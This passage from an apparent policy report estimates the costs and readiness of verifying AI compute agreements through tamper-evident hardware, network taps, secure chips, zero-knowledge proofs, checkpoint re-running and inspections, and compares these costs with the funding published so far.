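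Cost also depends on what the casing has to do. A *tamper-evident* casing only has to show an inspector that someone opened it, so it can probably do without a battery or a self-destruct mechanism. A *tamper-responsive* casing has to detect the attack and act before the attacker can change anything, for example by wiping the secret keys or discharging a capacitor to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with tamper-evident casings, which are enough for checking what a state has done. But if a state openly abandoned the agreement, only a casing that disables the chip would prevent further use.

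Repairs add a running cost. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 chips had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have about 54 interruptions a day. If a technician had to open a casing after one in ten of them, inspectors would need to witness the repair and reseal the casing nearly 2,000 times a year. At an assumed $1,000 each time, that is about $2 million a year.

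The table applies the whole formula to 100,000 chips over five years. Only the research figure is published.

| Cost | Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and prototypes | Published range | $10m | $100m |
| Testing and certification | Estimate | $5m | $20m |
| Devices | $1,000–$10,000 per server | $12.5m | $125m |
| Installation | $500–$2,000 per server | $6.25m | $25m |
| Five years' operation | 10% of device cost a year | $6.25m | $62.5m |
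| **Total** | | **$40m** | **$332.5m** |

The total is 1.3% to 11% of the $3 billion that the chips would cost. For a fleet of 10,000 chips, research and testing would make up most of the cost. At $10,000 per server, devices would cost more than a $100 million research programme once the fleet exceeded 80,000 chips.

The table leaves out lost performance. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between neighbouring H100s would take about 3% of a chip's computing power if the chip encrypted with ordinary operations. For 100,000 chips, that is equivalent to losing 3,000 chips, worth $90 million. Encrypting only the slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%, equivalent to $15 million. Dedicated encryption hardware would reduce both losses.

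Published timelines for FlexHEGs range from under two years to five, partly because the shortest covers only design and testing. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then retrofitted to existing chips. They estimated two to five years for the main design, including deployment. Both estimates assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart had low confidence in most of their estimates. Petrie and Aarne expected deployment in two to four years if the parts proved easy to integrate. Otherwise, it would have to wait until chip designers built the mechanism into new products.

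*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated flexible guarantees as needing research in April 2026, 17 months after the shortest of these estimates was published. Scher and Thiergart's estimate could still be right, because it assumed a kind of effort that no government has made.

### Network taps and their data

A network tap copies traffic without controlling the chip, so its casing only has to protect the tap. That avoids the cooling problem and makes the lower end of the price range more plausible. Scher and Thiergart estimated that equipment for gathering information such as power draw or network traffic would take one to three years, and warned that mass production could take many months or a couple of years. Amodo's pilot shows that the approach can work on a rack of Nvidia chips, but it provides little evidence of what millions of taps would cost.

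A tap's price and value depend on where it sits. The links between neighbouring chips carry terabytes of data per second, and Nvidia's version is proprietary, so tapping them would require new designs for some of the most advanced parts of the system. The connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second and use more open standards, so a tap there is easier to build, but it misses all traffic between chips within a server.

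Storage could also be expensive. If 12,500 taps each copied traffic at 100 gigabytes per second and kept one byte in a thousand, they would collect about 108,000 terabytes a day. Storing a month of that would require about $65 million of disks, assuming a price of $20 per terabyte. Keeping one byte in a million would reduce the cost to about $65,000. The verifier therefore needs a method that can catch cheating from a very small sample, or a device that analyses the traffic as it passes.

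Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to show, from fragments of traffic and low-level instructions, that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else. Petrie and Aarne's figure of 24 person-years for recording a computation is the nearest published guide to the software cost. Adding 10 to 40 person-years for the tap, by analogy with their secure processor, gives a development cost of $8.5 million to $22 million.

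Taps for 100,000 chips would cost about $39 million to $320 million over five years, including storage, under the same assumptions about testing, device prices, installation and operation as for the FlexHEG. The two ranges are nearly the same, mainly because both estimates use the same price per server. Determining which device is cheaper would require real quotations for both. Re-running declared work on a trusted cluster would be an additional cost.

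### Security built into new chips

Some of the necessary features already exist, such as the H100's support for confidential computing on a single chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a trustworthy version of this feature would take one to four years, and chips that destroy themselves when someone tampers with them would take one to five. Replacing the chips in use with ones that have these features would take longer.

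To calculate that delay, Petrie and Aarne assume that chipmakers would take one to four years to add the changes to all leading designs. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on data from the research institute Epoch AI, for the older generation to stop being useful for the most advanced AI work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. If growth in computing power slowed, older chips would stay useful for longer and the delay would increase.

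The cost depends mostly on whether owners wait to buy secure chips until they would have upgraded anyway. If they do, they pay only the extra cost of the security. A price increase of 1% to 2% on 100,000 chips at $30,000 each comes to $30 million to $60 million. Designing the secure processor as a reusable block would take 10 to 40 person-years, or $2.5 million to $14 million. Testing at the same level as for the FlexHEG, and an assumed $1 million to $4 million a year to issue licences and check records, bring the total to about $43 million to $114 million. This excludes chipmakers' costs of fitting the block into their own designs.

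If a treaty required secure chips immediately, the owner of those 100,000 chips would have to spend another $3 billion on replacements.

| Approach | Readiness | Published time | Published cost | Estimated five-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Prototype | 2–4 years | – | $5m–$35m |
| FlexHEG | Components and partial prototypes | Under 2 to 5 years | $10m–$100m for development | $40m–$333m |
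| Network taps | Pilot on one rack; analysis unsolved | 1–3 years for the equipment | – | $39m–$320m |
| Built-in security | Single-chip version on sale | 3.7–7.9 years to displace old chips | $30,000 per replaced chip | $43m–$114m, or $3bn more with early replacement |

The four approaches do different things, so the cheapest is not necessarily the best value. Location verification shows where a chip is but not what it computes. A FlexHEG can check the computation and stop it, while a tap can only report on it.

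### What industry already pays for

AI companies have their own reasons to buy hardware security, since they spend hundreds of millions of dollars training models that a thief could copy as files. Petrie and colleagues attribute the arrival of confidential computing to demand for such protection, and report that Amazon was developing network cards that would encrypt all traffic between its servers.

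The machines already contain other parts that a verifier could use. Nvidia's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors for jobs such as security and chip management. Modern network cards also have general-purpose processors, and can encrypt up to 800 gigabits per second. If a manufacturer agreed to run the rule-checking software on these parts, the price of a device could fall towards the cost of a firmware update. In the 100,000-chip example, cutting the price of a device from $10,000 to $1,000 would save $112.5 million.

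The secure processor could also be based on OpenTitan, a free, open-source security chip design. Petrie and Aarne prioritize tamper-evident casings over tamper-resistant ones, partly because they expect companies to develop the tamper-resistant ones commercially. EQTY Lab and Mithril Security already offer or are developing software that uses chip security to sign records of how a model was trained. Such software is the quickest route to some verification, but it cannot stop a developer from running other software without records.

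These savings are limited because companies do not design commercial security to resist the chips' owner. In April 2025 Nvidia's confidential computing worked only within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

Commercial security can make verification harder. If chips encrypt their traffic, a network tap records data that the verifier cannot read unless the owner shares the keys. Nvidia's confidential computing also blocked other companies' devices from reading the chip's memory directly. The FlexHEG design on a network card would need that access. Petrie and Aarne thought Nvidia might have to change this anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several servers.

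### What could raise the bill

The largest potential cost is replacing chips that turn out to be insecure. Baker and colleagues give the example of replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, which would cost $120 billion. Some flaws can only be fixed by replacing the chip, because manufacturers write part of its starting code permanently into the hardware. Replacing a separate verification device would cost $1,000 to $10,000, which is between 1/240 and 1/24 of the cost of replacing the eight chips it monitors. This is a strong argument for keeping verification hardware separate, even though security built into the chip can monitor the computation better.

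Hardware that is tested too little is more likely to need replacing. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. As of April 2025 only four devices, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines, had the top rating under FIPS 140, the American government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne thought that states could probably defeat the best existing casings, so certification alone would not be enough.

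A verifier would also have to pay much more than companies usually do for attacks on their products. Baker and colleagues found that companies rarely offer outside researchers more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw. A state that wanted to hide a large training run would gain far more than that by keeping such a flaw secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that existing components would also attract more attacks once an agreement relied on them.

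New chip generations bring further costs. A casing that fits one rack may not fit the next, and a newer network may be too fast for the secure processor to keep up with. If each generation required developers to repeat a fifth of Petrie and Aarne's $10 million to $100 million effort, that would add $2 million to $20 million per generation. Rival states may also use different chips, so the mechanism would have to work with several designs.

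Rival states would also need to vet each other's equipment. The owner of a data centre will worry that a tap contains a transmitter, and the verifier will worry that the owner has swapped the tap for a fake. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use one simple, open design, watch its manufacture, scan the devices and take apart a random sample. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers and taking the majority result, so that one compromised processor cannot determine it. This would triple the number of processors to buy.

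Destroying a random sample of devices to check for fakes is fairly cheap if cheating is useful only when it is widespread. If 1% of the devices are fake, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none of them (0.99^300). Destroying 300 devices would cost $0.3 million to $3 million, plus laboratory work. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, 1% is 1,000 chips, which is below the thousands that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale AI work. In a fleet of a million, 1% is 10,000 chips, enough for a serious violation. For the same chance of finding fakes that cover only 1,000 of those million chips, inspectors would need to destroy about 3,000 devices, which would cost $3 million to $30 million.

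## What it would cost to deploy proofs, re-computation and inspections

Verification devices have to be bought for every server, while the main expense of other methods is computing time or wages. A zero-knowledge proof needs no device in the developer's data centre and reveals no secrets, but today it costs roughly a thousand times as much as the training it checks. Re-running a random sample of the training is far cheaper, but it needs computers that both sides trust. Inspections need little new technology, but the other side has to let the inspectors in.

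### How a proof of training works

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with certain code on certain data, and wants to prove this without showing either. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the building blocks, which fit together like this:

1. The developer rewrites the training as equations. Multiplying two tables of numbers, for example, becomes a long list of multiplications and additions. The proof needs exact arithmetic, so the developer rounds every number to a whole number and calculates in a system that wraps around at a large prime, much as a clock wraps around at twelve.
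2. It records every intermediate value in the calculation. Cryptographers call this record the *witness*.
3. It publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of the model, the data and the witness. The developer cannot change any of them later without the fingerprint ceasing to match.
4. The verifier sends random challenges, and the developer's answers show whether the equations hold.
5. Some functions are awkward to write as equations. For these, the developer proves that each input and output appears in an agreed table of correct pairs.
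6. The developer repeats this for every training step, each starting from the model that the last one produced, and can combine the results into one short proof.

The fourth step works because two different curves of this kind can meet at only a few points. If the developer's claim is false, its curve differs from the true one, and the verifier compares the two at a point chosen at random from about 2^254 possibilities. The chance that the curves meet at that point is negligible. A method called *sumcheck* applies this idea to very large sums, halving the number of terms in each round, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

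Checking is quick, but the developer has to do far more work than the training itself. Xia and colleagues give four reasons:

- AI chips are fast at rough arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proofs use exact numbers of about 256 bits.
- The witness is huge. Proving one small training step of a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, around 200 times the size of the model at 16 bits per parameter.
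- The developer has to calculate a fingerprint of all this data. With one common method, committing to and proving 1.1 gigabytes took 463 seconds on a powerful server processor.
- The data may not fit in a chip's memory, so the chip has to process it in pieces or move it back and forth.

### The measured overheads

Most recent experiments use *LoRA*, which adapts a finished model by training a small add-on while the model's own parameters stay frozen. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved one LoRA training step on a single piece of text for six models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters. On one Nvidia A100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, the proofs took 122 to 249 seconds and the commitments another 156 to 554 seconds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for texts of 2,048 tokens (fragments of words).

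Xia and colleagues re-ran Liao's team's software, now called VeriLoRA, and timed the same step without a proof. They also timed proofs of inference (running a finished model).

| Measurement | What the proof covers | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step, one text | 3–13 billion parameters | One A100, 80 GB | 122–249 s, plus commitments | About 1,000 times |
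| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step, 2,048 tokens | Size not reported | Two to four 80 GB chips | 17–31 s | – |
| Xia and colleagues | One LoRA step, 64–2,048 tokens | 7 billion | One A100, 80 GB | 38–253 s | 5,000–11,100 times |
| Xia and colleagues | One LoRA step, 64–2,048 tokens | 13 billion | One A100, 80 GB | 45–327 s | – |
| Xia and colleagues | Inference, one layer, 1,024–2,048 tokens | 7 billion | One A100, 40 GB | 34–48 s | 249–341 times |

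The highest overhead, 11,100, is questionable. Dividing 253 seconds by 11,100 gives an ordinary step of about 0.02 seconds. But a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 trillion multiply-and-add operations just to read 2,048 tokens, which would take an A100 about 0.09 seconds at its top speed. A complete step would take roughly 0.2 seconds or more, putting the overhead near 1,000. The timed step and the proof may both have covered only the same part of the model, in which case 11,100 is right. An overhead of 1,000 is therefore a reasonable planning figure, and 11,100 is a high one.

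Frontier training is much larger than any of these experiments. Some openly available models have about a trillion parameters, nearly 80 times as many as the largest model in the table. A frontier run also takes many thousands of steps on thousands of chips, and each step covers many texts. LoRA is also easier to prove than full training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* estimates that training only the add-on cuts the number of equations about tenfold. When Abbaszadeh and colleagues proved full training in 2024, proving each step took 882 seconds for a network of only 10 million parameters.

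### A $100 million training run

Re-running 1% of a $100 million run costs about $1 million in computing. Proof overheads are measured on the same chip with and without the proof, so they convert directly into added computing costs.

| Method | Cost for a $100m run |
|---|---|
| Re-running 1% | $1m |
| Proving all of it, at the inference overhead (249–341 times) | $25bn–$34bn |
| Proving all of it, at 1,000 times | $100bn |
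| Proving all of it, at 5,000–11,100 times | $500bn–$1.1tn |

If proving a training run costs 1,000 times as much as the run itself, proving all of a $100 million run would cost $100 billion, enough to buy more than 3 million AI chips at $30,000 each. The developer could instead commit cryptographically to the whole run during training and prove only a random sample of steps afterwards, but proving even 0.1% of the run would cost another $100 million.

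Better hardware will help, but probably less than the headline speed-ups suggest. Xia and colleagues cite a design that made the sumcheck step about eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, because other steps became the bottleneck. They also tried four software improvements on one system, and the total time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. The most hopeful figure they cite comes from a company, Attestable, which reports proving the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one chip. That result has not been peer reviewed and covers inference, not training.

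Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Their plan relies on committing to the computation in real time and monitoring traffic between servers, but they list network taps fast enough for this as an open problem. Proofs under this plan would therefore need some of the same devices as the hardware approach. Xia and colleagues cite the paper under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

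### Proving the result instead of the training

Some researchers avoid proving every step of training. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as properly trained if it is close to the mathematical optimum for its data. This suits simple models better than large neural networks, whose optimum is unknown.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove how well a finished model performs on a test. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the developer commits to the model, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Proof time does not depend on how long the model was trained. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 such proofs for the largest model would cost about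 $730. These times cover only the model's main operations, and the benchmarks used artificial numbers.

This would suit a rule that a model must pass a safety test before release. It would not help enforce a limit on computation, because the proof does not cover how the developer produced the model. It also would not stop a developer from testing one model and deploying another, unless each answer from the deployed model came with a proof too.

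### Re-running a random sample

Re-running a sample builds on the snapshots that Shavit proposed in 2023. In its basic form it has five steps:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a complete copy of the state of the training.
2. It gives the verifier a fingerprint of each checkpoint, which fixes the record.
3. The verifier then picks some of the intervals between checkpoints at random.
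4. A trusted cluster loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen interval, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
5. The verifier checks the declared jobs against the analog sensors' readings.

The developer must not know in advance which intervals will be sampled, because it could then falsify only the others. The checkpoint must also include more than the model. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) also saved the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data, since a re-run without these may follow a different path. They reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Nobody has published a comparable result for a frontier run, in which thousands of chips work together and some of them fail.

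The verifier's chance of catching false training steps depends more on the number of intervals it checks than on the share of training they cover. In ReplayAudit's worked example, checking 10 of 200 steps has a 5% chance of finding a single false step and a 41% chance of finding at least one of ten. The next table applies the same formula to a $100 million training run, with 1% of the training re-run in each case. It assumes a model with a trillion parameters, 12 terabytes per checkpoint and disk at $20 per terabyte, the same price as for network taps.

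| Checkpoints | Intervals re-run | Re-running | Storage | Chance of detection if 1% of intervals are false | If 10% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | $1m | $0.24m | 10% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 100 | $1m | $2.4m | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | $1m | $24m | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A verifier who wants to catch small violations therefore pays mostly for storage. Drawing the sample every week would let the developer delete the other checkpoints, which would cut the $24 million storage cost of a 14-week run to about $1.7 million.

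Recording more detail during training can cost far more than re-running. Xia and colleagues cite a system that commits to the results between blocks of the model and later re-runs some of the blocks. It slowed training by 11% to 36%, which would add $11 million to $36 million to a $100 million run. Ordinary checkpoints cost less because developers save some anyway, in case a machine fails.

ReplayAudit also tried checking mostly the steps whose reported measurements looked unusual. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the cheater had changed the learning rate. When the cheater had skipped updates, which left little trace in the measurements, the audit took 38% longer than with a purely random sample. A state would know how the verifier ranked the steps and could make its false steps look ordinary, so a treaty verifier should rely mainly on random sampling.

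*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also favours re-running, on isolated computers, for now and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as an option for when they mature.

### The software that is still missing

A successful re-run shows that the declared code and data produce the declared result, but not that the code and data are what they seem or that the chips did nothing else. Four of the unsolved problems listed by Baker and colleagues concern software of this kind. The team-years in the table are rough estimates and assume teams of five.

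| Unsolved problem | What researchers have to produce | Team-years |
|---|---|---|
| System software protocol | A way to confirm which code a chip ran and where the model and data are, even if the developer disguised them | 3–6 |
| Code and data checks | Tests that detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run | 4–10 |
| Workload modelling | Estimates of how efficiently a job could have run on a given cluster, and how much power it would have drawn | 2–4 |
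| Network tap analysis | A way to confirm from copied traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work | About 5, already counted with the taps |

Workload modelling matters because a developer can hide work by pretending to be inefficient. If it declares that a job used the chips at 30% of their top speed when good engineers could have reached 40%, the job needed only three-quarters of the declared time, and the developer had the other quarter free for something else. On a $100 million run, that is $25 million of hidden computing. With a 5% error margin in the sensors, about another $5 million of work could go unnoticed.

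Leaving out the tap analysis, the research would take 9 to 20 team-years, or 45 to 100 person-years. At $250,000 to $350,000 per person-year, that comes to $11 million to $35 million, excluding computing for experiments. Finding enough people may be harder than raising the money. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a May workshop on re-computation, proofs, sensors and related methods drew just over 100 researchers and engineers. To finish the research, all of them would have to work full-time on these three problems for about six months to a year.

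### What a trusted cluster costs

At $2 per chip-hour, a $100 million run uses 50 million chip-hours, so re-running a 1% sample would take 500,000 chip-hours. Four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks could do that in about 72 days, or check about five such runs a year.

| Cost of a 288-chip trusted cluster | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers, network and cooling | $13m | $17m |
| Secure building and vetting of the equipment | $2m | $10m |
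| Five years of guards, engineers, power and repairs | $15m | $30m |
| **Total** | **$30m** | **$57m** |

Over five years the cluster could check 25 runs, at $1.2 million to $2.3 million per run. The chips cost $8.6 million, at $30,000 each. The other figures in the table are estimates. Exact re-runs may need the same type of chip as the original run, so two states that use different chips might need two clusters.

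Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The cluster holds the developer's model and data, so the developer must be sure that nothing leaks, and the verifier must be sure that the reported results are genuine. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes this easier by having ordinary chips do the heavy re-running in isolation, so that only a few simple devices need thorough vetting. Those devices calculate fingerprints, compare results and control what information leaves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes a similar approach to recording, using a gateway device to capture a cluster's traffic for later checks. If designs like these work, most of the vetting cost would fall on a handful of small devices instead of 288 chips.

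### Inspectors, whistleblowers and interviews

Keeping one inspector on site at all times takes about five people, so keeping two there takes ten. At $200,000 to $300,000 each for salary, travel, housing and interpreters, that is $2 million to $3 million a year per site. It would be cheaper to send five inspectors for a week every quarter and leave cameras running in between. Including preparation time, this would cost about one full-time salary a year.

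At two minutes per server, a team of five could count the chips in all 12,500 servers of a 100,000-chip data centre in about two working weeks. One inspector could check a random sample of 300 servers, the size used earlier to look for fake devices, in ten hours.

| Method | Main assumption | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent inspectors | Ten staff and 500–1,000 cameras per site | $10.5m–$17m per site |
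| Quarterly inspections | One full-time salary and the same cameras | $1.5m–$3.5m per site |
| Whistleblower programme | 10–20 staff, before rewards | $10m–$20m per state |
| Interviews | 200 people a year, five staff-days each | $5m–$7.5m per state |

Rewards for whistleblowers are harder to price. An engineer who reports a violation may lose their career and have to leave the country with their family, so a serious reward might be $5 million to $10 million. The programme would pay only when a report proved true, and the payment would be small compared with the harm of missing a secret training run.

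Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. The disagreement may be about how many people would know of a violation. If each insider has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a secret shared by 287 people (the number of named contributors to GPT-4) would come out 94% of the time. A secret shared by 20 would come out 18% of the time. In a state that punishes informers' families, the chance per person could be much lower than 1%, and insiders' decisions would not be independent. Interviews have the same weakness, since they depend on how well insiders can lie. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detection as a possible remedy, but warn that states could abuse it.

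### When access can replace technology

Whether inspections can stand in for missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart argue, depends on what the verifier needs to know.

| What the verifier needs to know | Technical method | Can inspectors replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the declared chips are | Location verification | Yes |
| That a data centre is not training a large model | FlexHEGs, taps or sensors | Largely |
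| That a permitted training run followed the rules | Taps with re-running, or proofs | Only if they see the code and data |
| That no hidden data centre exists | Tracking of the chip supply | Only in part |

Inspectors are most useful for locating chips. They can already count chips, seal racks and install cameras, while location verification still needs secure keys inside the chips.

Inspectors can also help enforce a ban on large training runs, because training needs chips to exchange far more data than inference does. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would mainly check cables and network equipment, without seeing any code. *Verifiable constraints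 on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* starts from a similar claim, that inference naturally divides into separate compartments and frontier training cannot.

A developer who is allowed to train only under certain conditions is much harder to inspect, because inspectors in the data centre cannot tell which data a run uses without reading files that the developer needs to keep secret. Inspectors therefore cannot replace the trusted cluster for this purpose, although they could guard it. They also cannot visit a site they do not know about. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Tracking chips also requires access, in this case to chip factories and their records.

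For tasks that inspectors can do, giving them access means spending on wages instead of research. Location verification, as estimated earlier, would cost $5 million to $35 million over five years for 100,000 chips. Quarterly inspections of a single site with that many chips would cost less and could begin as soon as the parties agreed. At 50 sites, quarterly inspections would cost $75 million to $175 million, and permanent inspectors would cost $525 million to $850 million. Location verification would be cheaper at that scale because the sites would share landmark servers.

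The number of sites to inspect could grow quickly. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheater could spread a training run across many data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to visit fairly small ones. Access therefore saves the most money while a few large data centres hold most of the chips. It also gives researchers time to finish the technology that would replace some of the visits.

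## How the money compares with the cost

The dedicated grants published for verification hardware since 2024 would cover 5% to 37% of the cost of a tested FlexHEG, or 2% to 14% of the cost of running FlexHEGs on 100,000 chips for five years. Funders have published no dedicated awards for the other approaches.

### Money and cost side by side

The hardware total is between $7.5 million and $15.5 million, of which $5.5 million has been awarded. The awarded part consists of $4.1 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2024 round, $0.8 million in separate prototyping grants, and TamperSec's 2026 grant of $0.6 million. The rest is the $2 million to $10 million that Longview Philanthropy announced for its 2025 call, for which it has published no awards. The total leaves out a possible duplicate entry, the grants to Ulyssean, and the contract that may have paid for ARIA's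 FlexHEG study, which together would add at most $0.7 million.

In the table, a "tested prototype" covers research and adversarial testing, but not manufacture. For FlexHEGs, the research would cost $10 million to $100 million and the testing $5 million to $20 million. For re-running a sample of the training, software research would cost $11 million to $35 million, and testing would cost the same as for FlexHEGs. Deployment of this method adds a trusted cluster. The prototype for inspections is a one-year trial of quarterly visits to one data centre. Deployment of inspections covers five years of visits to one large site, plus a whistleblower programme and interviews in one state.

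| Approach | Dedicated, awarded | Dedicated, only announced | Adjacent | Cost to a tested prototype | Cost to deployment, 100,000 chips, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware mechanisms (FlexHEG) | $5.5m | $2m–$10m | Up to $45m | $15m–$120m | $40m–$333m |
| Re-running a sample | None published | – | Counted in the next row | $16m–$55m | $46m–$112m |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | None published | – | $3m–$8m, estimated | No estimate | $100bn for each $100m run, at today's overheads |
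| Compliance research and inspections | None published | $5m–$20m | Amount unknown | $0.3m–$0.7m | $17m–$45m |

Most of the adjacent money for hardware is OBSIDIA's letter of intent, for up to $34 million. The rest is the two adjacent Survival and Flourishing Fund grants ($1.6 million) and the parts of ARIA's programmes that a verifier might use (up to about $9 million). The adjacent figure for proofs combines the estimated labour behind the nine papers with an equal share of one quarter's Ethereum Foundation grants, so it is the least certain figure in the table.

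| Hardware money counted | Share of a tested prototype | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Awarded: $5.5m | 5%–37% | 2%–14% |
| Awarded and announced: $7.5m–$15.5m | 6%–103% | 2%–39% |

The 103% figure would mean that donors had already paid for a tested FlexHEG. It is correct only if Longview spent the full $10 million on FlexHEGs and the research cost the published minimum. This is very unlikely, because Longview's call covered five kinds of work.

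The prototype ratio depends most on the cost of research. With testing held at $12.5 million, the awarded money covers 24% of the cost if research takes $10 million and 5% if it takes $100 million. Longview's missing figure changes the total awarded by a factor of two at most. For deployment, the price of each device matters more than the cost of research. Starting from the lowest estimate of $40 million, raising the device price from $1,000 to $10,000 per server brings the total to $209 million, while raising research to its maximum brings it to $130 million. A manufacturer's quotation would therefore narrow the range of the deployment ratio more than any disclosure by a donor. The number of chips also matters. For a million chips, the awarded money covers between 0.2% and 2% of the cost.

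*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, gives a narrower estimate of the research cost. It proposes a three-year programme of about $30 million to build a prototype at readiness level 5 or 6, leaving production to industry. The awarded grants come to 18% of that. The estimate isn't independent of the $10 million to $100 million range, because Ammann also worked on the FlexHEG study that produced the range. The 2024 round was ambitious by comparison. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hoped to get most components to level 6 or 7 in 12 months, with about a seventh of the money that Ammann and Dalrymple propose spending over three years to get a whole device to level 5 or 6.

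Location verification is the exception to the funding gap. A tested version would cost roughly $3.5 million to $12 million, which donors could have covered from the hardware money already announced. Most of the published money went instead to FlexHEGs, which can do more but are more expensive.

### Nuclear verification as a yardstick

Three public budgets show roughly what governments pay to check promises about nuclear weapons. The figures below are rounded to mid-2020s levels, so they are useful for little more than comparing orders of magnitude. The last column divides each budget by the dedicated hardware grants, which average $1.8 million a year from 2024 to 2026.

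| Budget | Approximate sum per year | Multiple of hardware grants |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites | €150m ($165m) | 90 |
| The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs a worldwide network of sensors | $130m | 70 |
| Nonproliferation research at the US National Nuclear Security Administration | $700m | 380 |

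The American research budget is the closest comparison, since the AI grants also pay for research. But that budget covers satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, so part of it buys working equipment.

The two international bodies spend most of their money on operations, so it is fairest to compare their budgets with the running cost of AI verification. Keeping permanent inspectors at 50 data centres would cost $105 million to $170 million a year, about as much as the IAEA spends on safeguards in more than 180 states. A FlexHEG system for 100,000 chips would cost $8 million to $67 million a year over its first five years. AI verification therefore looks affordable for governments, if the technology works.

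The nuclear analogy fails in several ways, some of which raise the cost of AI verification and one of which lowers it. Uranium and explosions leave physical traces that an inspector can measure without learning how a bomb works. The same AI chips can do both permitted and forbidden work, and the evidence is in files that the owner has good reason to hide, which makes the research harder. Chip designs also change every year or two, while a reactor runs for decades, so a verification device for AI chips goes out of date faster. But AI companies already buy security features that a verifier could reuse, and nuclear inspectors had no commercial market of that size to draw on.

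The IAEA's safeguards budget grew after states had signed treaties that required inspections, and no such treaty exists for AI. The better precedent is Project Vela, the American programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests, which Amodo cites as a model. The Pentagon's research agency began it in 1959, four years before the treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. But the government that paid for Vela also planned to use the results.

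### Have the neglected problems found money?

Baker and colleagues judged in early 2025 that most of the problems they listed had received little or no work. Many of the computer security experts they interviewed said they did not usually study the threat of a state colluding with its own chipmakers and cloud providers. Baker and colleagues allowed for some exceptions. Hardware security was already an active field, though arguably not at the level of security a verifier would need, and AI companies presumably modelled their own workloads to use chips efficiently.

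The next table compares their eleven technical problems with the money and work on record since then.

| Problem | Since early 2025 |
|---|---|
| System software protocol | Nothing published |
| Design attestation | OBSIDIA, up to $34m, for commercial buyers |
| Chip security features | Trustless TEE, $1.2m, adjacent |
| Adoption in leading chips | Nothing published |
| Network tap analysis | Amodo's pilot |
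| Network taps | Amodo's pilot and tap designs |
| Trusted clusters | Small demonstrations under discussion |
| Code and data checks | Nothing published |
| Workload modelling | Amodo's analysis of power readings |
| Analog sensors | A priority in Longview's call, awards not published |
| Tamper-proofing | TamperSec, $0.6m |

Eight of the eleven now have some activity, but only tamper-proofing has a published award for verification made after early 2025. Ulyssean's tools may address another. The judgement therefore still holds for funding but is now too pessimistic about the work under way. Amodo's projects, for example, now include ways to fingerprint network traffic and to prove that a machine has wiped its memory.

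Baker and colleagues also asked for red teaming, and some has begun. According to Amodo, the start-up Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification devices inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo does not say which government pays or how much, so the totals here exclude this public spending.

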